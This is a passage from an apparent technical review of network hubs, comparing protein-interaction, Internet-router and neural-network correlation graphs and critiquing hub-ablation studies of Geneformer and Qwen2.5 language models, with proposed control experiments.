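However, the ratio can fall below 1 without any redundancy. Suppose three features each shift a target by the same average amount, their effects vary independently between cells, and the effects simply add. Removing all three features then changes the target by three times as much on average as removing one. The standard deviation also grows, by a factor of √3, so d grows by only √3 and R is √3/3, or 0.58. The same calculation for two features gives 0.71. These values are close to the reported 0.59 and 0.74. The calculation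 assumes that d is the mean change divided by its standard deviation, as the companion paper defines it.

Another result supports the same conclusion. The eighth group mixed features for DNA repair with features for cell division. Less closely related features should be less redundant, but the group's ratio was 0.56, slightly lower than the average for the other groups.

Some redundancy may still exist, because in several groups removing the third feature added almost nothing once the first two were gone. Independent effects make this harder to explain, but changes that are correlated across cells could also leave d nearly unchanged. Repeating the calculation with the mean changes, before dividing by the standard deviation, would show how much redundancy remains.

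### What the hubs do

None of these experiments tested the hubs as a group. In a second kind of intervention, Kendiukhov amplified 14 features in immature immune cells and checked whether the model's output moved towards that of mature cells. All three features from layer 17 moved the output in that direction for every tested cell, but by very small amounts. However, Kendiukhov chose the 14 features because they track maturity, not because they had many edges.

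A hub in Geneformer is also not necessarily a hub in a living cell. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that Geneformer's features reflect which genes are active together but contain little information about which genes control which. The companion paper tested its selectively traced graphs, from Geneformer and a second cell model, against an experiment that suppressed individual genes in K562 cells. The graphs predicted the direction of the response correctly 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted targets responded more often than other genes, at the 5% significance level, for only 36 of the 599 suppressed genes (6%), when about 30 would be expected by chance.

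The study suggests that Geneformer could be fragile if someone disrupted its roughly 70 largest hubs, by analogy with the claim that hub proteins are essential to a cell. This is the closest it comes to a conclusion about safety or reliability. A researcher could test it by ablating the 72 hubs together, measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting genes in cells it has not seen, and comparing the result with ablations of many random sets of 72 features that fire as often and as strongly as the hubs.

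## Protein hubs, Internet routers and the role of position

The suggestion that Geneformer would be fragile at its hubs draws on older research on proteins and the Internet. A hub can matter because of its position, if many paths run through it and its loss cuts other nodes off from one another. It can also matter merely because it has many edges, and each edge is another chance to take part in something important. High-degree nodes usually have high betweenness too, so comparing hubs with all other nodes cannot separate the two explanations.

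A better test is to hold degree fixed and check whether position still predicts anything. If it doesn't, a list of degrees is as useful as the whole graph, and calling a hub a "bottleneck" adds no information.

### Yeast hubs and lethal deletions

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) removed nodes from two simulated networks, one scale-free and one with nodes joined at random, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges. Removing a random 5% of the scale-free network's nodes left the average shortest path between the remaining nodes unchanged, because most of the lost nodes had few edges. Removing the 5% with the highest degree doubled the average path length. In the random network, both kinds of removal had nearly the same effect.

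In *Lethality and centrality in protein networks*, Jeong, Mason and colleagues (2001) looked for the same weakness in living cells. They graphed 1,870 yeast proteins, with 2,240 edges for the physical interactions between them. Biologists had already deleted many yeast genes one at a time and recorded which deletions killed the cell. A protein is essential if the cell cannot live or reproduce without it.

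About 21% of the yeast proteins with five or fewer edges were essential, compared with about 62% of those with more than 15. Only about 0.7% of the proteins, roughly a dozen, had more than 15 edges, so the 62% is imprecise, but Jeong and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.75 between degree and lethality. They concluded that yeast's robustness depends partly on the positions of individual proteins in the network.

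Deleting a gene is an intervention, so the result is good evidence that hub proteins are more often vital. It is much weaker evidence about why, because the analysis sorted proteins by degree alone and did not compare proteins with the same degree but different positions in the network.

### Essential interactions

By 2006, other groups had found the same link between degree and lethality in worms and flies. He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, proposed an explanation that does not depend on position. In their account, some interactions are essential, meaning that the cell dies if the two proteins cannot interact. The yeast proteins SPT16 and POB3, for example, must pair up to help copy DNA. Deleting either protein prevents the interaction, so both proteins are essential. If essential interactions are scattered at random across the network, a protein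 with many edges is more likely to have at least one.

Their network had 4,126 proteins, of which 836 (20.3%) were essential, and 7,356 edges, of which 807 joined two essential proteins. To find out how many such edges chance would produce, they rewired the network 10,000 times while preserving the degree of every protein. The rewired networks had an average of 592.6 such edges, and none had more than 807.

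The choice of null model greatly changed the estimated excess of edges between essential proteins. If every protein had the same degree, about 0.203² × 7,356 = 302 edges would join two essential proteins by chance, and the excess would seem to be 505. But essential proteins have more edges, so they are connected to each other more often even in a shuffled network. A null model that preserves each protein's degree reduces the excess to 214.

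He and Zhang assumed that essential interactions account for this entire excess. The chance that any given edge is essential is then

a = (807 − 592.6) / 7,356 = 2.92%

Next they placed the estimated number of essential edges at random in the real network, which made 8.7% of the proteins essential on average. They then marked more proteins as essential at random until the total reached 836. This gave b = 12.64%, the chance that a protein is essential for a reason unrelated to its interactions.

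A protein with k edges is nonessential only if it escapes the other causes, with probability 1 − b, and if none of its edges is essential, with probability (1 − a)^k. The chance that it is essential is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − a)^k

For k = 5, (1 − a)^k is 0.862. Multiplying by 0.8736 gives 0.753, so P is about 25%.

| Edges (k) | Predicted chance of being essential |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6% |
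| 1 | 15.2% |
| 5 | 24.7% |
| 10 | 35.0% |

The formula doesn't use a protein's position in the network, yet its predictions were close to the observed shares of essential proteins among those with up to 10 edges. About 5% of proteins had more edges, too few for a reliable comparison. The formula also worked for proteins outside the network. It predicted that 12.6% of the 1,952 yeast proteins with no known interactions would be essential, and 11.9% were.

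The two parameters were less stable across data sets. In a larger collection of yeast interactions, a was 4.2% and b was 3.5%. In a smaller one, they were 7.4% and 21.8%. He and Zhang attributed the differences to errors and gaps in the data. But if b varies sixfold with the choice of data, its value depends as much on the data set as on yeast itself.

They also tested position directly. Among proteins of similar degree, the essential ones did not have higher betweenness or higher closeness (a centrality based on a node's average distance to all others). Removing edges between essential proteins did not lengthen the network's paths more than removing other edges did.

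### Modules instead of bridges

Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, repeated the test of position on six yeast networks built from different kinds of evidence. In one experiment, they removed all the essential proteins and measured the share of proteins that remained in the largest connected piece. They compared this with the effect of removing the same number of nonessential proteins with the same degrees. In the network from small-scale studies, the largest piece held 57.8% of the proteins after the essential proteins were removed and 55.1% after the nonessential ones were removed. Removing the essential proteins did not do clearly more damage in any of the six networks.

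They also correlated several centralities with essentiality, before and after holding degree fixed. If B is the ranking by betweenness, E is essentiality, D is degree and τ is the rank correlation between two of them, the correlation with degree held fixed is

[τ(B,E) − τ(B,D) τ(D,E)] / √[(1 − τ(B,D)²)(1 − τ(D,E)²)]

The subtraction takes away the part of the correlation that betweenness owes to its link with degree.

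| Source of the network | Proteins | Betweenness | Betweenness, degree fixed | Eigenvector | Eigenvector, degree fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered database | 2,316 | 0.15 | −0.002 | 0.15 | 0.064 |
| Small-scale studies | 3,224 | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.23 | 0.094 |
| Interactions reported at least twice | 2,752 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.107 |
| Purified protein complexes | 1,994 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.12 | −0.007 |
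| Computer predictions | 4,135 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.046 |
| Two-hybrid screen (direct contacts) | 400 | 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.05 | 0.027 |

Betweenness had no statistically significant correlation with essentiality in any network when degree was held fixed. Someone who looked only at the raw correlations would have concluded that bridges between parts of the network are essential.

Eigenvector centrality kept a small but significant correlation in four of the six networks. *Subgraph centrality*, a score that counts the walks that start and end at a node, behaved similarly. *Subgraph Centrality in Complex Networks* had reported that this score finds more essential yeast proteins than degree. Zotenko and colleagues found that degree was the better predictor in all six networks, but their results still allow some role for a protein's immediate surroundings.

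That residue is a problem for He and Zhang's model. If essential interactions are scattered at random, the essentiality of two proteins that do not interact should be independent, even if they have neighbours in common. The filtered database contained 1,849 pairs of proteins that did not interact but had at least three neighbours in common. In 1,135 of these pairs, both proteins were essential or both were nonessential, whereas the model predicted 945. Three other networks also had significantly more matching pairs than predicted. (The researchers left out the remaining two because the model was not meant for networks whose edges stand for membership of the same complex.)

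Zotenko and colleagues proposed that essentiality is largely a property of modules, dense groups of proteins that work together. In the network from small-scale studies, one module had 107 proteins that help build ribosomes, the cell's machinery for making proteins, and 88 of the 107 were essential. A protein in such a module has many edges because the module is large and dense, and it is essential because the cell needs what the module does. Degree and essentiality then rise together without either causing the other.

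Their procedure risked circularity because it selected modules rich in essential proteins, so hubs outside those modules would be less often essential under almost any theory. To test for this, they reassigned the label "essential" at random 100,000 times, keeping the degrees of the labelled proteins the same, and selected modules again each time. In the network from small-scale studies, 32% of the hubs outside the selected modules were essential, compared with 48% under random labels. The other five networks showed the same kind of gap. A weaker link between degree and essentiality remained outside the modules in most networks, so modules explain much of the pattern but probably not all of it.

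Song and Singh (2013), in *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules*, divided each protein's edges into those within its own biological process and those leading to other processes, which are the edges that would make it a bridge. In a network of 4,031 proteins and 15,073 direct contacts, the correlation with essentiality was 0.25 for edges within a process and zero for edges between processes. In two other networks, edges between processes did correlate with essentiality (0.21 and 0.22), but less strongly than edges within a process (0.35 in both).

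Module membership did not fully explain which proteins were essential, however. Within essential complexes, the essential proteins tended to have more edges than the nonessential ones, especially to other members of the complex. Song and Singh suggested that the essential proteins may do more to hold the complex together.

### Well-studied proteins

All of these analyses depend on which interactions biologists have looked for. In a typical experiment, a researcher picks one protein as "bait" and records which others bind to it. Proteins with a known role in disease serve as bait far more often than obscure ones.

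Schaefer, Serrano and Andrade-Navarro (2015), in *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements reveals differences*, found a correlation of 0.52 between a human protein's degree and the number of studies that had used it as bait. Cancer proteins appeared to have far more edges than other proteins (p < 10⁻¹⁶). But when the team compared cancer proteins with 10,000 random sets of proteins that had served as bait about equally often, the difference in mean degree was no longer significant (p = 0.06). The difference in medians was still significant, so part of the difference may be real.

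Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, asked whether uneven research attention to proteins could by itself produce a power law. They combined 41,862 studies into a human network of 17,865 proteins and 471,693 edges. Its degrees passed the goodness-of-fit test for a power law (p = 0.35), although the fitted tail covered only proteins with at least 278 edges. Among individual studies with at least 200 interactions, networks that failed the test outnumbered those that passed by about 3.5 to 1.

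The team then merged studies that had each failed the test for a power law. Random batches of 100 studies produced a power law in 53% of trials, and batches of 300 did so in 83%. The number of times each protein had served as bait also followed a power law by the same test, which suggests that the pattern in the merged data comes from how often each protein was used as bait.

This can happen even if no proteins interact. Suppose researchers use a protein as bait t times, test it against all n other proteins each time, and get a false positive with probability f. Its own tests give it about t × n × f false edges, and tests of other proteins add roughly the same number to every protein. Blumenthal and colleagues simulated this for a true network with no edges, using n = 16,777, f = 1/1,700 and real bait counts. Each use as bait adds about 10 false edges, so a protein used 100 times would get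 roughly 950, rather than 1,000, because some repeat. The simulated network passed the power-law test (p = 0.35).

The hubs changed as well. The 50 proteins with the highest degree in the combined network were rich in cancer proteins. When the team counted only the edges a protein gained when another protein was the bait, the top 50 were rich in chaperones, which help other proteins fold. Chaperones are plausible hubs because most proteins need them. But two other corrections produced different lists, and nobody knows which list is most accurate.

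In their simulations, Blumenthal and colleagues compared only two candidates for the true network, one scale-free and one random, neither of them realistic. Once the false-positive rate exceeded a threshold between 0.6% and 2.5%, it was no longer possible to tell the two apart by their observed degrees. Estimates of that rate in real experiments range from 10% to 40%. Blumenthal and colleagues do not claim that the real network lacks a power law.

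Wang, Clark and Ma’ayan (2015), in *Dynamics of the discovery process of protein-protein interactions from low content studies*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about scale-free structure. They put 50,478 mammalian interactions in order of discovery and found that a given protein's interactions tended to be discovered in bursts, as would happen if each discovery attracted further study. In their simulations, proteins whose interactions were discovered at a strongly accelerating rate appeared only when the underlying network had a power law, which they took as support for a power law in the real network. Their simulations included no false positives, which are central to Blumenthal and colleagues' argument, so the two results do not directly conflict.

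The link between hubs and lethality could also be inflated because biologists study essential proteins more and so may record more of their interactions. The link is weak in two-hybrid screens, which test many proteins systematically. But Zotenko and colleagues point out that these screens also miss many interactions within complexes, and He and Zhang attribute the weak link to the screens' false positives. The link does appear in the network of purified complexes, which came from two genome-wide experiments, so research attention is unlikely to explain all of it.

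The belief in power laws has also influenced how biologists build graphs. Blumenthal and colleagues note that WGCNA, a tool with more than 17,000 citations that builds correlation graphs from gene activity, sets its parameters so that the degrees fit a power law well, which means that finding a power law in the resulting graph is not a discovery.

### Routers at the core or the edge

Albert and colleagues also tested a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 edges. According to their preprint, removing a random 2.5% of the nodes did not change the average shortest path, while removing the 2.5% with the highest degree more than tripled it. The idea that an attacker could break the network apart by disabling a few hubs became known as the Internet's "Achilles' heel".

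Each node in that map was an autonomous system, not a machine. An autonomous system is a network controlled by one organization, such as an Internet provider or a university. Willinger, Alderson and Doyle (2009) explain in *Mathematics and the Internet* that an edge between two of these nodes represents a business relationship. Removing a node therefore means removing an organization's entire network. A claim about physical equipment needs a graph of routers, the devices that forward traffic.

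Even for routers, a list of degrees isn't enough to locate the hubs. In a graph of 13 nodes, one node (H) might have four edges, eight have two and four have one. These nodes can form a star, with H at the centre of four arms of three nodes each. Removing H breaks this graph into four pieces of three. With the same degrees, H can instead sit near one end, with three single nodes and a chain of nine attached to it. Removing H then detaches the three single nodes but leaves the chain intact. Removing the third node of the chain, counting from H, does more damage because it splits the graph into two pieces of six, even though that node has only two edges. It also has higher betweenness than H (55% against 45%), whereas H's betweenness in the star is 82%.

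Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) made this argument using realistic engineering limits in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*. They built four small networks with the same power-law degrees. One, SFnet, had its hubs at the core, while another, HOTnet, imitated Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, and had them at the edge.

How strongly a network's hubs connect to one another can be measured by multiplying the degrees of the two nodes at the ends of each edge, adding up the products, and dividing by the largest total possible for those degrees. SFnet scored 1.0, a network typical of preferential attachment scored 0.61, and HOTnet scored 0.34. Random growth or rewiring almost never produces a network like HOTnet, so researchers who study only random models will miss it.

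Engineers have good reasons to build such unlikely networks. A router's total traffic is limited, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long-distance cables are also expensive, so it makes sense to combine traffic from many users before sending it far. Routers with many connections therefore belong near homes and offices, while fast routers with few connections belong in the core. For example, Abilene's backbone linked routers in 11 American cities and had no hubs.

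Under these limits, HOTnet could carry 5.76 × 10¹¹ bits per second, more than a hundred times SFnet's 4.89 × 10⁹. SFnet's central hubs became overloaded while most of its other routers were nearly idle. Deleting those hubs crippled SFnet, as the Achilles' heel argument predicts. In HOTnet, deleting a high-degree router cut off only its own low-bandwidth users. Deleting low-degree routers at the core did the most damage, but even after many of these deletions HOTnet carried more traffic than an intact SFnet.

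HOTnet is a toy network designed to resemble the Internet, so its performance alone proves little about the Internet itself. Abilene's published wiring is stronger evidence, and Doyle and colleagues checked it against other academic and commercial networks. The Internet can route around a missing router more easily than it can cope with a hijacked one, and they see its real fragility in attacks, such as worms, that exploit the rules computers use to communicate.

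Measurement again helped create the hubs in early maps of Internet routers. These maps relied on traceroute, a program that lists addresses along a path through the Internet. Willinger and colleagues describe how some providers' technology hides the equipment inside their networks, so that a system spanning a country can appear in traceroute data as one router with many connections. *Why Mapping the Internet is Hard* (2004) proved that sampling by paths can also make degrees appear to follow a power law, with the share of nodes of degree k proportional to 1/k below the mean degree, even in a random graph that has no heavy tail.

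### Testing position in a neural network

With degree held fixed, betweenness predicted nothing more about yeast proteins, but moving the hubs from the core to the edge greatly changed a router network. We therefore can't tell from a neural network's degree distribution whether its hubs are bottlenecks.

The test needs an outcome measured outside the graph. Albert and colleagues measured damage by the length of the remaining paths, which is a property of the graph. Removing nodes that many shortest paths pass through will nearly always lengthen paths, whether or not the system uses those paths. Better outcomes are cell death for proteins, delivered traffic for routers, and the change in predictions after an ablation for a language model.

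A researcher could pair nodes that have the same degree but very different betweenness, ablate each one and compare the damage. The pairs should also match on anything that affects how many edges the method can detect, such as how often and how strongly a feature fires. These factors are the equivalent of bait counts in protein research. If ablating the high-betweenness nodes still does more damage, position has predictive value. If it doesn't, the hubs may still be important, but because of what they compute or the group they belong to.

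Some graphs cannot support the test. In Kendiukhov's exhaustive graph of Geneformer, all edges start at layer 5, so every directed path is a single edge. No feature lies between two others, so every feature has a betweenness of zero. Testing the proposal that the graph's hubs are bottlenecks would require a graph that also traces effects from one later layer to the next.

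## Hub neurons in Qwen2.5

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed hubs as a group, which Kendiukhov did not do with Geneformer. They studied Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from Alibaba, and set 1% of the units in one layer to zero. Zeroing the units with the highest degree made the models' exam scores collapse, while zeroing randomly chosen units barely changed them.

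The units that Zheng and colleagues call neurons are dimensions of the residual stream, meaning single entries in its vectors. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 896 of them, and the 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120. Each is a running total to which every earlier component can add, unlike an MLP neuron, which has its own incoming weights.

As a model reads a text, each dimension produces a series of values, one per token. The edge between dimensions i and j is the Pearson correlation of their series:

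rᵢⱼ = Σₜ (hᵢₜ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼₜ − h̄ⱼ) / √[ Σₜ (hᵢₜ − h̄ᵢ)² × Σₜ (hⱼₜ − h̄ⱼ)² ]

Here hᵢₜ is the value of dimension i at token t, and h̄ᵢ is its average over the text. The correlation is 1 if the two dimensions rise and fall in proportion, −1 if they move in opposite directions, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Every pair of dimensions has an edge, so each text gives a complete weighted graph for each layer. The paper does not specify whether a negative correlation lowers a node's degree or raises it by the correlation's absolute value, and the two rules can produce different hubs.

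None of these edges can be causal. When the model processes a text, values in one layer affect only later layers, so two dimensions of the same layer never influence each other. They correlate because the same earlier components write to both.

### Predicting perplexity from the graph

Zheng and colleagues first asked whether the graph predicts how well a model handles a text. They measured this by perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that come next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

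For each model, they collected about 10,000 texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens and trained probes, small models that predict perplexity from the correlations. The linear probe multiplies each correlation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The other probe has a layer of 32 neurons between the correlations and the prediction. The table gives R², the share of the variation in perplexity that each probe explained on texts not used to train it.

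| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, 32 neurons | Graph, linear | Graph, 32 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The graph still explained more than 60% of the variation when the team kept only the strongest 1% of edges. Graphs from middle layers predicted best. The graph's advantage over activations was smaller when probes predicted the year of an artwork or the location of a place from a text about it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best R² for artworks was 0.55 from the graph and 0.46 from activations. For places, it was 0.71 from the graph and 0.64 from activations.

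The correlations are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain information that the full set of activations lacks. Zheng and colleagues conclude that topology contains much richer information than activation, but their activation probe apparently used only one number per dimension, or 768 numbers for GPT-2, whereas the graph contains 294,528 distinct correlations. A fairer activation baseline would also include each dimension's variance.

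It should also receive the length of the text. Correlations between unrelated series scatter around zero by about 1/√t for a text of t tokens, which is 0.06 for 256 tokens and 0.03 for 1,024, so a probe can partly infer a text's length from its graph. Later tokens have more context and are usually easier to predict, so length should be related to perplexity. A probe trained on length alone would show how much length contributes.

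### Removing the hubs

To test whether the same hubs recur across texts, the team averaged each model's graphs over many texts, for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and took the 50 dimensions with the highest degree in each. Nearly 40 of the 50 were also hubs in the graph of every text. If rankings were random, a given dimension of the smaller model would reach the top 50 in 5.6% of texts.

Zheng and colleagues call this stable core a default network, after a set of brain regions that stay active when a person rests. Some stability is expected, though, because a model uses the same weights for every text. Null models for correlations, such as shuffled activity, could show how much of the stability needs explaining.

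Setting the top 1% of dimensions in a middle layer to zero at every token reduced the models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, by between 45.4% and 69.8%. Ablating the 1% with the highest activation reduced it by at least 20%, and ablating a random 1% reduced it by less than 1%. The three ablations ranked in the same order by effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that also takes images, on an object-counting task.

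The paper does not say whether these drops are relative or in percentage points, but they are almost certainly relative. A fall from 60% to 30%, for example, is a relative drop of 50% but a drop of 30 points. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 11.73% of its accuracy and ended just above 51%. If that loss is relative, the model started at about 58%, and a relative loss of 57.5% from the hub ablation would leave 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. If both losses are in points, the model started at about 63% and the hub ablation left about 5%. A damaged model can score that low if it stops giving valid answers, but the other models' results in the table also fit relative drops.

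| Qwen2.5 model | Dimensions removed (about) | Reported drop | Original accuracy if the drop is relative and ends at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9 | 45.4% | 46% |
| 1.5B | 15 | 57.5% | 59% |
| 3B | 20 | 61.6% | 65% |
| 7B | 36 | 66.6% | 75% |
| 14B | 51 | 69.8% | 83% |

The last column is close to the scores Alibaba has published for these models, which rise from about 47% to about 80%. Hub ablation therefore seems to have reduced all five models to guessing. The growing drops are not evidence that larger models depend more on their hubs, because larger models start with higher scores and so lose more points when reduced to guessing.

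The ablation establishes that Qwen2.5 depends on these dimensions. Degree in the correlation graph was also a better guide to them than activation, at least as the team measured it. It remains unclear whether a dimension matters because of its place in the graph. An experimenter cannot remove a correlation directly. Setting a dimension to zero deletes its values, and its edges disappear only as a result.

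### Pruning and false answers

If hubs matter most, a model should keep most of its accuracy without its lowest-degree dimensions. Zheng and colleagues zeroed these dimensions in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model lost 2.86% of its accuracy with 10% of the dimensions removed and 11.73% with 25% removed, and it stayed above chance until about half were removed. With 25% removed, it scored above 51%, compared with 30% when they chose the dimensions using WANDA, a method designed to remove individual weights.

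The missing comparison is removing randomly chosen non-hub dimensions. If a model performs equally well after that, degree is useful for identifying a few dimensions to keep but is of little use for choosing among the rest.

The team also tried to detect hallucinations, the false statements a model produces. They paired the 817 questions of the TruthfulQA benchmark with their true and false answers, and trained probes to classify the 5,918 resulting texts as true or false. Graph probes were up to 9.73% more accurate than probes that used activations. However, the models processed the benchmark's answers instead of generating their own, so the experiment tested whether a graph distinguishes true text from false text. A hallucination monitor would have to work on a model's own mistakes and beat a classifier that uses only the words, since false answers may differ in style. Keeping all answers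 to a question in either the training set or the test set would prevent repeated questions from inflating the probe's accuracy.

As further evidence, the paper gives a coupling index for each question:

C = C_TT + C_HH − 2C_TH

C_TT is the average similarity among the graphs of true answers, C_HH is the average among false answers, and C_TH is the average between the two groups. C was positive for more than 80% of questions, which Zheng and colleagues take to mean that true and false answers have distinct graphs. As written, though, their formula also compares each graph with itself, and that similarity is always 1. For example, if a question has three true and four false answers, and any two different graphs have a similarity of 0.9, then C_TT is 0.933, C_HH is 0.925 and C is 0.058, even though similarity doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. If the team's code left out the self-comparisons,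 the 80% is meaningful, because shuffled labels would then make C positive about half the time.

### Massive activations

One rival explanation for the hub ablation result is that the ablation deleted a few enormous values the model needs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found such values in many language models in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged about 2,557, while the median size was about 0.2. Massive activations occurred in only two of the model's dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

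Setting these four values to zero in one layer reduced LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, and its perplexity became too large to compute. Zeroing four values of median size did no harm. Replacing the massive values with their averages over 100 texts also did no harm, leaving accuracy at 68.94%. The model depends on the values being present, but they carry almost no information about the text.

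Sun and colleagues found that after massive activations appear, attention heads direct most of their attention to the tokens that hold them. The researchers interpret these activations as a constant bias that the model has learned. When they trained models with an explicit bias added to attention, massive activations did not develop.

If the hubs in Qwen2.5 include dimensions with massive activations, zeroing them would wreck the model whatever their degree. Sun and colleagues ran their interventions on LLaMA2, so someone would need to check this in Qwen2.5. The random control was unlikely to reveal it, because nine dimensions drawn at random from 896 have only a 2% chance of including either of two particular dimensions.

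Ranking dimensions by average activation might miss them as well. A value of 2,557 at one token adds only 5 to a dimension's average over 512 tokens. LLaMA2-7B's second-largest massive activation is negative, at about −1,507, so it would lower the average unless the ranking ignored signs. The ranking could instead favour outlier features, which are dimensions with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them held massive activations. This could explain why removing hubs did more damage than removing the most active dimensions.

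### A single extreme token

Massive activations might account for the damage, but a hub also needs strong correlations with many other dimensions. A single token can supply them.

Suppose two unrelated dimensions vary around zero with a variance of 1, but both take the value s at one of a text's t tokens. Their correlation is then about

r = s² / (s² + t)

For s = 50 and t = 256, r is 0.91, although the dimensions are uncorrelated across the other 255 tokens. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the same spike gives an r of 0.71, so this is another way that text length affects the graph.

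The spikes need not be equal. If one dimension takes the value a at the shared token and the other takes b, the correlation is

r = ab / √[ (a² + t)(b² + t) ]

In a hypothetical example, 895 of the 896 dimensions take a value of 5 at the first of 256 tokens, while one takes a massive value of 2,000. Two ordinary dimensions then have a correlation of 0.09, but the massive one has a correlation of 0.30 with each of the others. Its degree is about 267, compared with 80 for the rest. One token makes it a hub, and it would be a hub in every text where that token appears. The same dimension could therefore have a stable high degree and cause a collapse when removed, even if the graph's structure contributed to neither.

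This remains a hypothesis for Qwen2.5. Two massive dimensions would create only two hubs, so nearly 40 stable hubs would require dozens of dimensions with unusually large values at the same token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that attention heads compute very different vectors from these tokens than from others, which is one sign that the tokens are unusual in other ways too.

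The extreme token can come later than the first position. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has massive activations at the first full stop, unless the text begins with the special token that marks its start, in which case they occur at that token. A test for Qwen2.5 should therefore locate extreme tokens by their values and recompute the hubs without them. Another option is to correlate ranks instead of values, so that a shared spike in a text of 256 tokens adds only about 0.01 to the correlation, however large the spike is.

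### Large communities

Brain imaging suggests a third explanation. Neuroscientists build correlation graphs from scans of brain activity, and they long identified hubs by degree. Power, Schlaggar and colleagues (2013) argued in *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks* that degree in such graphs largely reflects the size of the community a region belongs to.

For example, suppose a graph of dimensions contains one community of 100 and another of 20. Every pair within a community has a correlation of 0.6, and pairs across the two communities are uncorrelated. Each member of the large community then has a degree of 59.4, and each member of the small one has a degree of 11.4. The 100 "hubs" are interchangeable, and none of them connects the two communities.

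Power and colleagues looked instead for regions that take part in several subnetworks and places where several brain systems lie close together. Both methods identified a common set of regions that differed from earlier lists of hubs. A common score for how evenly a node's edges are spread across subnetworks, or communities, is the participation coefficient, P = 1 − Σ (kᵢₛ / kᵢ)², where kᵢ is the degree of node i and kᵢₛ is the number of its edges to community s. A node with all its edges in one community scores 0, and one with edges spread evenly over four communities scores 0.75. *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions* uses this score to separate connector hubs from provincial hubs, which are central only within their own community.

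Liu and Tian (2014) addressed a related problem in *A Data-Driven Method to Reduce the Impact of Region Size*. Many brain graphs use small cubes of tissue as nodes, so a large region contains many nodes with similar signals, and these nodes raise one another's degree. Their corrected score leaves out edges within a region and adjusts the remaining edges for the size of the region at the other end. The same correction would work for Qwen2.5, with communities of dimensions in place of brain regions.

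Community size could also explain the ablation result. Hubs from one large community carry similar signals, so removing the top 1% of neurons might delete most of one signal, while removing a random 1% deletes a little of many. The collapse would then show that the model depends on what the community represents. Zheng and colleagues did not measure communities in their graphs and left the question to future work.

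### Controls that would separate the explanations

The three rival explanations, and the idea that position in the graph matters, all make predictions that researchers could test on the same models.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activations | Zero the hubs at extreme tokens only, then at all other tokens only | Nearly all the damage comes from the extreme tokens |
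| A single extreme token | Recompute degrees without extreme tokens, or from rank correlations | The hubs lose their high degree |
| Community size | Remove lower-degree dimensions from the hubs' own community | The damage is about the same |
| Position in the graph | Remove dimensions that match in degree and community size but differ in participation coefficient | The damage depends on the participation coefficient |

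In the last two experiments, the groups should also match in mean, variance and largest value. Otherwise, one group may contain more of the signal. Another control could be to remove random directions from the stream whose total variance equals that of the hubs.

Replacing the hubs with averages is informative only if each kind of token has its own average. A massive dimension averages close to 5 over a whole text, instead of 2,557, so inserting that average everywhere is nearly as destructive as inserting zero. Sun and colleagues averaged the massive values themselves.

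More than one explanation can be true. Massive activations might cause most of the collapse in accuracy while community size determines which other dimensions rank highly. If the last experiment shows no effect of position, the result will resemble that for yeast proteins, where betweenness predicted nothing once degree was fixed.

### Critical neurons without a graph

Researchers can also find indispensable units without computing correlations. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked its neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set neurons to zero in that order, adding each to those already zeroed, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. They did this for 21 models, including seven sizes of Qwen2.5.

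Removing three neurons from Qwen2.5-0.5B raised its perplexity from 18 to 1.76 million. Breaking the 14B model took four neurons, and breaking the 32B model took 45. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, removing between three and seven neurons reduced the scores on seven benchmarks to exactly zero. Some of these benchmarks are multiple-choice exams on which guessing earns points, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Such neurons could be targets for sabotage, a security risk that Qin and colleagues raise. Removing them is a poor way to eliminate one dangerous ability, because it eliminates every other ability too.

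The reported proportions are less reliable than the counts. If three neurons are 5.9 in every 100 million, Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 51 million neurons, or roughly one for every 10 parameters. But a neuron needs 896 weights to read this model's residual stream, so 51 million cannot be the number of distinct neurons.

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to 1.59 million, while removing any one raised it to at most 18.5 and removing three raised it to at most 24.9. Ablating hubs one at a time could therefore miss a set that the model cannot function without.

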